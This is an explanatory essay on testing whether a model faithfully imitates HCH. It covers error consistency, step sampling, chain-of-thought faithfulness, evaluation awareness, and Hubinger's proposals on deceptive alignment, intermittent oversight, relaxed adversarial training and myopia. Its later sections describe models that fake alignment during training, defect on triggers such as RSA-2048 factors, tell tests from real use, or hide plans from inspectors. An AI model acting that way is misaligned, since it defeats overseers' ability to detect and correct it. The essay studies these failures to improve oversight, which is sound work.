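M may still be a good imitation of HCH, because HCH is a much larger tree than the small one. A deeper tree would also correct some of the small tree's mistakes, since one more level might let somebody read a trial that everyone above had been guessing about. People are inconsistent, so the same tree might not repeat its mistakes if it ran again. The proper baseline is therefore a second run of the same tree. Ideally, the same people would take part after enough time to forget their answers. Otherwise, the developer can use new people with the same training and instructions, though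 they will probably repeat fewer of the mistakes than copies of one person would.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) adapted a statistic for comparing the mistakes of people and image-recognition networks, called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. The table compares three sets of invented results with the first run, which got 80 of the 200 questions wrong.

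| Compared with the first run | Questions wrong | First run's mistakes repeated | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second run of the same tree | 80 | 60 of 80 | 0.58 |
| A tree one level deeper | 35 | 25 of 80 | 0.25 |
| M | 30 | 20 of 80 | 0.19 |

M is clearly less like the first run than the second run is, but it looks much like the deeper tree. If the second run had repeated only 35 of the 80 mistakes, its error consistency would have been 0.06, since 32 repeats would be expected by chance. M's failure to repeat mistakes would then have been uninformative, because the people would have repeated them little more often than chance.

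*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the number by supposing that the second system copies some of the first one's answers and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of copied answers, so the second run behaves as if it had copied 58% of the first run's answers. When their accuracies differ, the statistic can't reach 1. A model with 30 mistakes could score at most 0.42 here, even if the first run had made all 30 too. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using questions that people get right half the time, because the statistic then equals the copied share however accurate the model is.

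They also found that the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 questions. A test with 200 questions could separate 0.58 from 0.19 but not 0.25 from 0.19, so it couldn't distinguish M from the deeper tree. People also vary. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the error consistency between pairs of people on a visual grouping task averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so a single pair of runs is a poor baseline.

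The test is more informative if the developer chooses mistakes that extra levels of the tree wouldn't correct. Suppose the only reference book the people may use misprints a boiling point as 78°C, when the measured value is 87°C. Unless somebody has a reason to doubt the book, a tree of any size will answer 78°C. If M has the same book and answers 87°C, it has information the tree doesn't. The particular wrong answer matters here, but error consistency ignores it and counts two systems as consistent even when they fail on the same question for unrelated reasons.

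A model can fail this test even if its developer trained it only to imitate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes a common finding that a more capable model trained only on a weaker supervisor's answers can become more accurate than the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is 70% accurate because the two know different things. A language model that starts with knowledge Hugh lacks could correct him in the same way, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. But Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that strong models can also learn a weak supervisor's wrong answers along with the right ones.

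How M produces its answers also affects the result. As in Möhn's experiments, a model that always returns its most probable answer will leave out mistakes that people make only occasionally. The developer should have M draw its answers at random, according to the probabilities it assigns them, so that it doesn't look better informed than the people it imitates.

### Unfolding an answer into steps

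The small tree shows what people would do, but it can't answer the questions M is meant for. For those, the developer can ask M to fill in the tree. M gives an answer, then lists the questions a person would have asked, the replies, and how the person combined them. It does the same for each reply until the questions are small enough to answer directly. With ten questions per person and four levels, the tree has 1,111 steps. People check a random sample of these steps, judging whether someone who read the replies could reasonably have written the answer.

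If a proportion $p$ of M's steps are faulty, the chance that $n$ checks all find no fault is $(1-p)^n$. With a fault rate of 1% and 300 checks, this is about 5%. So if people check 300 steps and find no fault, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, every unfolded answer would still contain about eleven faults.

| Checks, all clean | Highest fault rate still plausible | Chance that all 1,111 steps are sound at that rate |
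|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 0.0015% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 65,000 | 0.0046% | 95% |

The true rate may be much lower than the one in the middle column, but clean checks are the developer's only evidence for that. A developer would make 65,000 checks in order to rely on answers that nobody will ever unfold. For a single answer, it would be easier to check all 1,111 steps.

This arithmetic assumes that faults occur independently. If they cluster in a few answers, checking whole answers is safer. Checking 59 whole answers and finding no faults would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one answer in twenty contains a fault. This also takes about 65,000 checks. Sampling is weakest against a long argument with a single hidden flaw, like those in Barnes and Christiano's debates.

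The developer might save labour by checking only the most important steps, but those are hard to identify. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each written step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer, by restarting the model many times before and after the step. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark did not change the chance, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. AI judges who read the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the accuracy the measurements would have allowed.

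Handing the checks to other models is also risky. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges to grade analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, but marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. All three accepted one claim that hidden null characters would make a program overflow its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. When they had to quote evidence from the code, the judges accepted almost nothing.

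Two human experts with the same information agreed only moderately, so human checks are also imperfect. If checkers catch half the faults in the answers they review, 300 checks that find no faults rule out only fault rates above about 2%.

### Whether the model used the steps it gives

A sound argument for an answer may have nothing to do with how the model found it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined several methods, one of which used something like a memorised table for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

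This is harmless if somebody checks every step, because a correct sum is correct however the model found it. It matters when people check only a sample, or when the conclusion depends on what the steps leave out. M could justify the newer drug with a hundred sound steps about its benefits and never raise the question whose answer counts against it, and each checker would still see a reasonable step.

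Most of the evidence concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

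In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of admission ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training than on size. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a hospital that sees only the final answers would miss most of these admissions.

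These figures don't directly measure how often explanations mislead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that such tests may exaggerate the problem. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. For an imitation of HCH, the omission is still serious even if the rest of the explanation is accurate. If M chose the newer drug because the question hinted at it, the people in the tree might have chosen differently.

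To find out whether the model used its steps, the developer has to change something and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Reading the steps isn't enough because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, a perfectly consistent chain of steps could be either real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation made up afterwards.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school mathematics, Google's Gemma ignored the altered step and still reached the right answer 94.5% of the time. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it ended with a wrong answer 40.9% of the time. In further tests, the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the type of error. So the written steps may reveal little about where the answer comes from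 on easy questions, while on hard ones the model relies on them enough that one bad step can spoil the result. Hugh would probably notice an obvious arithmetic slip too, so a model that ignores one isn't necessarily a bad imitation.

*Position* (2026) describes a check that a hospital could carry out without altering the model's reasoning. The tester changes whatever was given as the deciding factor in that reasoning. If M's stated reason for choosing the newer drug is that the older one harms the kidneys, the hospital can ask again and include a trial that found no such harm. If M still chooses the newer drug but gives a different reason, its first explanation was at best incomplete.

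### Making the answer depend on the steps

HCH has a defence against invented explanations, because the person at the top has only the replies from below to work with. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this structure helps a language model. It compared three ways of reasoning about 1,200 multiple-choice questions: writing ordinary steps, writing subquestions and answers in a single text, and answering each subquestion separately without seeing the original question.

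| | Ordinary steps | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the prompt favoured a wrong answer | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

Writing the steps as subquestions made the answers depend much more on the steps, but it didn't protect the model from a misleading prompt. Answering each subquestion separately did protect it, but lowered accuracy by about four points. This supports the idea that each copy should see only its own question, since a misleading suggestion then can't reach most of the tree.

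The final step also needs care. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models fact-checking tasks in which the answers to a few yes-or-no questions determine the verdict. On average, the verdict matched the model's own answers about 72% of the time. When the researchers changed some of those answers and asked for a new verdict, both verdicts matched the answers given at the time in only about 49% of cases. The models could often judge the claim directly, and many kept their original verdict regardless of what the changed answers implied.

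Telling the models to trust the edited answers helped little. When the model instead passed the yes-or-no answers to a program that worked out the verdict, the gap in the fact-checking task fell to three percentage points or less for the eight models tested. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in combining the answers. In a task that involved predicting what computer code would do, however, stronger models seemed to skip the written steps and work out the result from the code.

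A developer could run a model as a tree, with separate sessions for the subquestions and a program to combine the replies wherever a fixed rule exists. Most questions have no such rule, so somebody has to weigh the replies. Even with separate sessions, the model can still answer each subquestion in a way that nobody sees. Running the whole tree also gives up the speed that was the reason for training M to answer alone.

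### Different models that pass the same tests

If M gave HCH's answer to every possible question, users could rely on its answers as much as on HCH's, whatever happened inside M. In the same way, someone who only wants a sorted list doesn't need to know whether the computer used Quicksort or Mergesort. The two procedures work differently, but as *Beyond accuracy* notes, their output is always the same.

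No test covers every possible question, so a model could match HCH on the test questions and differ from it on others. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the problem formally: if two models would produce the same test results with the same probabilities, no analysis of those results can tell them apart. A model that passes could therefore be any of a class of models, some of which may behave differently outside the test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow its rules when the prompt made clear that it was being evaluated and to behave differently when the prompt didn't. This proves that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

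Current models can tell tests from real use, which this behaviour would require. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it covers also differed between test and real-use prompts.

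The benchmark measures what models can do when asked directly. It doesn't measure how often they consider the question unprompted, or whether doing so would change their answers. Being asked may itself make a model more suspicious, and the scores are reliable only if models answer honestly. Still, a developer can't assume that M treats a test like any other request.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe the case that would matter most here, in which an AI system confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. They expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap between the system and its overseer widens. The people checking an imitation of the ten-level tree would each be much less capable than the tree, so a convincing wrong answer could pass all three tests.

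One precaution is to choose the test questions after M has answered them. If the hospital draws its sample from last month's real requests, M's answers can't have depended on which ones people would later check. This works well for the comparison with a small tree, because the people don't consult M. It works less well for the other two tests. In the agreement test, people have to send M new questions, and a request to unfold an answer into 1,111 steps doesn't look like ordinary use.

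Random samples also miss rare cases. If M departs from the tree on one request in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including such a request. A deceptive model could depart from the tree only on such rare requests.

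## Inspecting how the model reaches its answers

To tell apart models that pass the same tests, someone has to look inside them and find out what they are aiming at.

Suppose a developer trains M to imitate HCH on thousands of questions about drugs. In all of them, the people in the tree prefer whichever drug keeps patients alive longest. At least three kinds of model would do well in this training:

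- An honest predictor works out what HCH would say and gives that answer.
- A survival maximiser picks whatever makes patients live longest. It isn't trying to match HCH, but in training the two always agreed.
- A deceptive model also has survival as its goal, but it has worked out that it is in training and that training will change this goal if its answers differ from HCH's. It gives HCH's answers for as long as it expects the training to continue.

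Suppose a patient is dying, and continuing treatment would give them three more weeks of life with constant nausea. HCH and the honest predictor would advise stopping treatment. The survival maximiser would advise continuing. The deceptive model would advise stopping if the question came up in training and continuing if it came up after release.

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a loss that specifies what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue what the loss specifies. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger stressed the difference between the loss that trainers use and the objective that a model learns to follow internally. The survival maximiser and the deceptive model are both failures of inner alignment. The deceptive model is an example of deceptive alignment, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes as an AI becoming aware of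 its situation and faking the desired behaviour to avoid further changes to its goal.

The deception serves the model's goal. If the model predicts that it will get 10,000 questions in training and ten million afterwards, giving HCH's answers to the first 10,000 keeps training from changing the goal, so the model can pursue it on the other ten million.

Hubinger has argued that training may find a deceptive model more easily than an honest predictor. An honest predictor must have exactly the right target. If it has learned to predict "what a good doctor would say" instead of what HCH would say, its goal gives it no reason to correct the mistake. A deceptive model has a reason, because its goal survives only if it keeps matching what training rewards. This argument is about which models are easy to reach, not how often real training reaches them. Hubinger and colleagues later made a more hopeful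 argument about language models trained only to predict text. They think prediction is such a simple objective that these models pose the easiest inner alignment problem that they know of. But a text predictor may predict what an AI system would write instead of what a person would, and later rounds of training could change its aim.

### Inspecting each new model

Hubinger's first procedure, intermittent oversight, adds an inspection to Christiano's training loop whenever the target of training changes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes it roughly as follows:

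1. The developer starts with a model $M_n$ that has passed inspection, and trains $M_{n+1}$ to imitate a person consulting $M_n$.
2. Before $M_{n+1}$ takes over as the person's assistant, a person helped by $M_n$ inspects it. This overseer uses transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a model, and looks for questions that would make it behave badly.
3. If the overseer finds nothing serious, $M_{n+1}$ becomes the assistant and the next round begins.
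4. If the overseer finds deception or another dangerous fault, the developer has to fix the training or find a different approach.

The inspection is fairly independent evidence because the loss did not reward the model for passing it. If the inspection finds a fault, the developer can also restart training from just before the fault first appeared. To find that point among 1,000 saved versions from a round of training, the overseer can inspect the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change for the worse, and so on. This takes about ten inspections.

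The weakness is that the model trains for some time between inspections. If it becomes deceptive in that time, the overseer has to catch a model that is already trying to hide something. The model may also have become stronger than its overseer by compressing what it imitates. Even a stronger overseer could fail to catch it, since hiding a plan inside a neural network may be easier than finding one.

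Training a new model after a failed inspection also makes the inspection less independent. Suppose the training always produces deceptive models, and the inspection catches 95% of them. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, the chance that a deceptive model gets through within 20 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A developer who fails many inspections in a row should therefore change the training method instead of repeating it until a model passes.

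The first model needs inspection too. Hubinger thinks a network with random starting values is very unlikely to be deceptive, because it contains no information about its training. This is less certain for a language model already trained on much of the internet.

### Making the inspection part of the loss

Hubinger's second procedure uses inspection throughout training. His essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* begins with why good behaviour in training is weak evidence. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably $m$ times, and that beforehand we considered every failure rate equally likely. The chance that it behaves unacceptably at least once in the next $n$ answers is then

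$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million acceptable answers, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 answers and about 50% for the next million. "Acceptable" is a low standard here, and an answer that made an honest mistake about a drug would meet it.

The formula also relies on questions after release being just like the ones in training, but a deceptive model would check for differences. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well until those factors appear in its input. It could check them with one multiplication, but no tester can produce them. A simpler model could behave well until a certain date.

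In ordinary adversarial training, a second system called the adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the trainers penalise the failures. The relaxed version lets the adversary describe an input that it can't produce:

1. The adversary describes a kind of situation, such as "the question contains the factors of RSA-2048".
2. The overseer estimates how likely that situation is after release, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it happens.
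3. The training adds the product of these two probabilities to the imitation loss as a penalty.
4. The model changes to reduce the total, and the adversary looks for the next weakness.

If $\alpha$ is a situation and $w$ is the weight on the penalty, the total loss is roughly

$$L_{\text{imitation}} + w \max_{\alpha} \, P(\alpha)\, P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha).$$

For example, if the overseer estimates a 1% chance that the factors appear and a 30% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.003 times $w$. To estimate the 30%, the overseer has to look inside the model, perhaps for a part that multiplies numbers in the input and compares the result with RSA-2048.

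The overseer should be suspicious by default, so a model that nobody can inspect gets a high penalty even if it is harmless. The method therefore works only if a capable model exists that is also transparent enough to satisfy the overseer. Hubinger considers this the hardest requirement to meet.

The main advantage over intermittent oversight is that training pushes the model away from deception from the beginning, so with luck it never becomes deceptive. The model is also more likely to pass the overseer's checks, because passing them is part of what it learns. The drawbacks are much more work for the overseer and a new danger. Training can make an overseer less suspicious of a model with a harmful plan either by removing the plan or by making it harder to see, and the loss rewards both equally. If hiding the plan takes a smaller change to the model than removing it, training will probably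 hide it.

One reader complained that this amounts to training the AI to be deceptively aligned, and Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns. He is particularly worried that the overseer will notice something wrong, the penalty will go up, and the warning will then disappear as training continues. This would look like success, but the developer couldn't tell from the penalty whether the model had improved or the problem had only become invisible.

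### Why Hubinger would check for myopia

For this reason, Hubinger would rather have the overseer check for a simpler property that rules deception out than look for deception directly. His main candidate is myopia. A check for deception can only show that a model isn't deceptive yet. Once a model is deceptive, it works against the check, and an overseer who caught clumsy attempts early in training may miss the first competent one.

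In this debate, a myopic model is one that chooses its output by how well it meets a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, rather than by what the output will cause. A model that deceives gives something up now for a later benefit. If a model's goal concerns only the present answer, the later benefit doesn't serve that goal, so the model has no reason to deceive.

Hubinger's version limits what the goal is about, rather than its time horizon. One commenter pointed out that a system with a goal covering only the next second would use up all the world's resources in half a second if that helped. That system's goal still concerns the state of the world, while the goal of an HCH imitator would be only to match HCH's answer.

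Hubinger thinks such limits may be quite common. Anything that acts in the world needs an accurate picture of it, and keeps that picture accurate by updating it rather than by changing the world to match. A weather forecaster, for instance, tries to make the forecast match the weather but doesn't try to make it rain.

The check for myopia has to meet two conditions. Every myopic model must be free of deception, and the overseer must correctly judge whether a model is myopic whenever the model isn't deceptive. The second condition is much weaker than requiring the overseer to see through a skilled liar, but it is enough only if a model always fails the check for a while before it becomes deceptive. Suppose M begins to consider how its answers will affect its later training, but hasn't yet given a dishonest answer. M is no longer myopic, but it isn't hiding anything, so the overseer can still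 catch the change and the penalty can still make M myopic again.

The buffer could fail if a single training update took the model from honest to skilfully deceptive, which becomes more likely as models become more capable. Widening the buffer would help, but it would also rule out more harmless, useful models. Hubinger developed these ideas around 2020, and some of his views have since changed.

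He also says the check doesn't cover the possibility that a myopic model might search for a strategy, or build another system, that isn't myopic. The overseer would therefore have to confirm that whatever the model creates is myopic too.

### Whether a myopic model can do far-sighted work

In November 2021, Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) proposed a plan based on myopia. Researchers would describe a simple, natural class of models that can do all the work we want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive. They would then find a way to test whether an honest model belongs to that class, steer the model into the class early in training, and keep it there for the rest of training.

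Yudkowsky thought the plan failed at the first step. He compared it to the fable of the mice who agree that a bell on the cat would solve their problem. He said a powerful AI system would have to do something like design advanced nanotechnology. He argued that such a design has to work over hours and days in the physical world, so it is far-sighted whatever the system looks like inside.

Hubinger agreed that the model would have to think about distant consequences, but said it would do so only to find the answer HCH would give. Similarly, a historian working out what Napoleon would have ordered the next morning has to plan a campaign, but isn't trying to win the war.

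The commenter TekhneMakre took Yudkowsky to be proposing something like a conservation law: if a system's plans reliably reach distant, specific results, something in the system must have reasoned about those results. Yudkowsky endorsed this. Hubinger accepted it too, but didn't think it affected his proposal, because reasoning about the future is different from having a goal about the future.

Wentworth tried to locate the disagreement by restating Yudkowsky's view, which he understood to be that a myopic solver can't solve a far-sighted problem. If Hubinger's model solved one by giving HCH's answer, the far-sighted part would be HCH, which would then be dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. Hubinger replied that HCH was probably just too weak, and that the myopic model could have a stronger target, such as imitative generalization.

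Another commenter, dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, said this only moved the problem. If the process being imitated would sometimes deceive people, a good imitation would too, and an imitation too poor to reproduce the deception would probably also be too poor to reproduce the useful planning, since both come from reasoning about consequences. Hubinger said it was obviously true that a good imitation would reproduce the deception, and that the solution was to imitate something that wouldn't deceive anyone. Such a process is too slow to run directly, so the imitation provides the speed and HCH has to provide all the safety.

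That answers dxu only if HCH itself is trustworthy, which depends on the people, the messages and the instructions. But it does separate the risk that HCH recommends a harmful plan from the risk that a model pretends to follow HCH. Myopia protects only against the second. As one reader put it, the model would be far-sighted about the world of the people it imitates, but short-sighted about its own training.

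TekhneMakre's more lasting objection was that such a model would be very unnatural. To imitate HCH well, a model must be able to plan, allocate its own effort and anticipate distant effects. Only a small change is then needed to direct these abilities at some goal in the world, and TekhneMakre expected that to happen by default. Hubinger agreed that it would happen by default, but not that it was inevitable.

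Hubinger cited LCDT as evidence that such a model is possible. LCDT is a decision rule under which a system assumes that its choices can't affect any other agent, including its own future self. Such a system has no reason to deceive anyone, because it assumes deception wouldn't work. Another commenter expected an LCDT system to reason very badly about HCH, which is made of agents, because it would assume that nothing it did while simulating HCH could change how the simulated people behaved. The commenter thought LCDT probably removed the bad incentives but was too broken to be useful. Hubinger didn't expect the final answer to look much like LCDT.

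The plan's later steps also have a problem. The test for myopia only has to work on honest models, and training is supposed to keep every new model honest. One reader asked how the developer would know that a stronger successor was honest enough for the test to apply. If some other property guarantees that honesty, myopia seems unnecessary. Hubinger's work on buffers is an attempt at an answer, since small steps from one honest model to the next would keep the test valid. Hubinger guessed that developing the test would be the hardest part of the plan.

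### What in training would favour prediction

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had asked a more basic question in an earlier discussion. If HCH is pursuing some goal X, what feature of the training selects for a model that aims to do what HCH would do, rather than one that aims to achieve X? Both models have to reason about how to achieve X, and they will usually give the same answer.

Ngo was sceptical of myopic training in general, which rewards each action separately instead of rewarding a whole sequence for how it turns out. He pointed out that any such scheme has a far-sighted equivalent. If an overseer gives action $a$ in situation $s$ the score $M(s,a)$, then a learner that plans ahead will make exactly the same choices if its reward is

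$$R = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is any action available there, and $\gamma$ is the weight the learner gives to the future. The subtracted term cancels what the learner expects to gain later, leaving only $M(s,a)$. The two kinds of training therefore favour the same behaviour, and using the short-sighted one tells us little about how the model thinks. Ngo, Shah and Abram Demski, also a safety researcher, all doubted that myopic training would usually produce myopic thinking.

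Shah still saw a benefit, because small errors in a reward for results can make a catastrophic action worthwhile, while small errors in a person's approval of individual actions usually don't. MONA, a more recent method, uses the same idea. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner discusses how MONA trains a model to take actions that a person considers good in general, so that the model doesn't learn to exploit the reward over several steps. This limits which actions training rewards, but doesn't check what the model is aiming at.

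Hubinger had a partial answer to Ngo. If the agent being copied has an odd habit, a model that imitates the agent will reproduce it, while a model that pursues the agent's goal will not, and this difference can show up in the imitation loss. Suppose a habit makes HCH depart from the best way to achieve X on 5% of questions, and the model pursuing X gives HCH's answer a probability of only 1% on those. This adds $0.05 \times 4.6$, or about 0.23, to that model's average loss, so training favors the imitator. If HCH were flawless at pursuing X, this advantage would disappear. HCH's mistakes therefore help an inspector tell the two models apart, as long as the training questions bring those mistakes out.

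But a deceptive model would also copy the odd habits, because it is predicting HCH too. The loss can distinguish an honest predictor from a survival maximiser, but not from a deceptive model that predicts equally well. In the 2021 exchange, Ngo asked again why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't end up with HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with some substitute goal, and said this was why the plan also needed inspection. So the case for a myopic imitator depends heavily on tools that can reveal a model's goals.

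### What an inspector would have to find

Hubinger listed what the overseer should be able to see: the facts the model is using, the factors its decisions depend on most, what it would do in situations nobody can create, and the goal of any search it runs internally. For the hospital's three models, it would be enough to know what their decisions depend on. If an inspector could change a model's internal estimates one at a time, holding the others fixed, they could see whether its advice changed.

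| What the inspector changes | Honest predictor | Survival maximiser | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What HCH would say | Advice changes | No change | Advice changes while it expects more training |
| Which treatment makes patients live longer | No change | Advice changes | No change until it thinks training is over |
| Whether training is over | No change | No change | Advice changes wherever its goal and HCH disagree |

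The inspector has to find a prediction of HCH inside the model and also show that nothing else determines whether the model uses it. The second step is needed because the honest predictor and the deceptive model both have such a prediction. This test is demanding because a model may not keep its estimates in separate places, and the results would have to hold on questions the inspector never tried.

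A complete explanation of the model's workings would settle the matter, but researchers are now less focused on getting one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts, because a complete account has proved difficult and the company needs tools now to investigate misbehaviour. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety within 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. A developer who wanted to train an imitation of HCH today couldn't count on having a full explanation, though these decisions don't show that one is impossible.

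### Turning internal activity into words

Anthropic's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and the company already uses such translations to monitor its models. One tool for this is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages many of these tables to link activity in the middle of a network to words. If someone asks a model for the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, the lens might show "Japan" partway through the network, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

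Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the J-lens called the J++ lens. The J-lens takes an average over positions in a text, and some positions give very noisy results that spoil it. The J++ lens sorts the model's activity into clusters, makes a separate table for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each table, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. In early tests, it was more reliable than the J-lens at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

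With such a lens, an inspector might see "training" or "pretend" appear while M is answering a question about drugs, which would be a danger sign worth investigating. If the words don't appear, the inspector has learned less, since the lens may have missed them. And if Olah is right that very capable models use concepts people don't have, there may be no words for some of what matters. The lens could also reveal that M represents what a person would say, but a deceptive model would represent that too, so the lens can't show that M is honestly predicting HCH.

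Activation oracles offer a more direct approach. Anthropic introduced them in December 2025 as language models trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about their own internal activity. An inspector could ask whether M is trying to match HCH's answer or using it as cover for something else, but it would be hard to know whether to believe the reply. To train an oracle for this question, the developer would need examples of activity from models known to be honest predictors and from models known to be deceptive, and the deceptive examples would have to resemble deception that arises on its own. Without such examples, the oracle might learn to give the answers its trainers expect, which is also how the reporter in the vault example could fail. An oracle's answer that M is predicting HCH would therefore be weak evidence. The oracle would be more useful for finding leads, such as a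 mention of hidden instructions, which the inspector could then check by changing the model's activity.

Lindsey's team doesn't consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In intermittent oversight, an unreliable tool still adds something to the other checks. Such a tool would be riskier in relaxed adversarial training, because training would constantly push the model toward whatever the tool misses.

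### Reading the model's written reasoning

The simplest way to inspect a model is to read what it writes before it answers. If M writes that it will agree with the tree until it is released, a reader can detect the plan without examining M's internals. But written steps don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and a model that can do the work without writing it down leaves less to read.

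Recent models are moving in this direction. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason tools for inspecting internal activity are more urgently needed.

Written reasoning can therefore reveal signs of danger, but finding none is weak evidence that there is no danger, and becomes weaker as models improve. Written reasoning also can't show that M is predicting HCH, since a deceptive model could write out a prediction that looks sincere. Training on the text has the same weakness as relaxed adversarial training. If the trainers penalise suspicious reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or by no longer mentioning it.

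A developer could leave M's written reasoning out of the loss so that the reasoning stays informative. But the training loop for HCH teaches M to answer without going through the subquestions. As M gets better at this, it needs to write down less, and an inspector may have only the answer to read.
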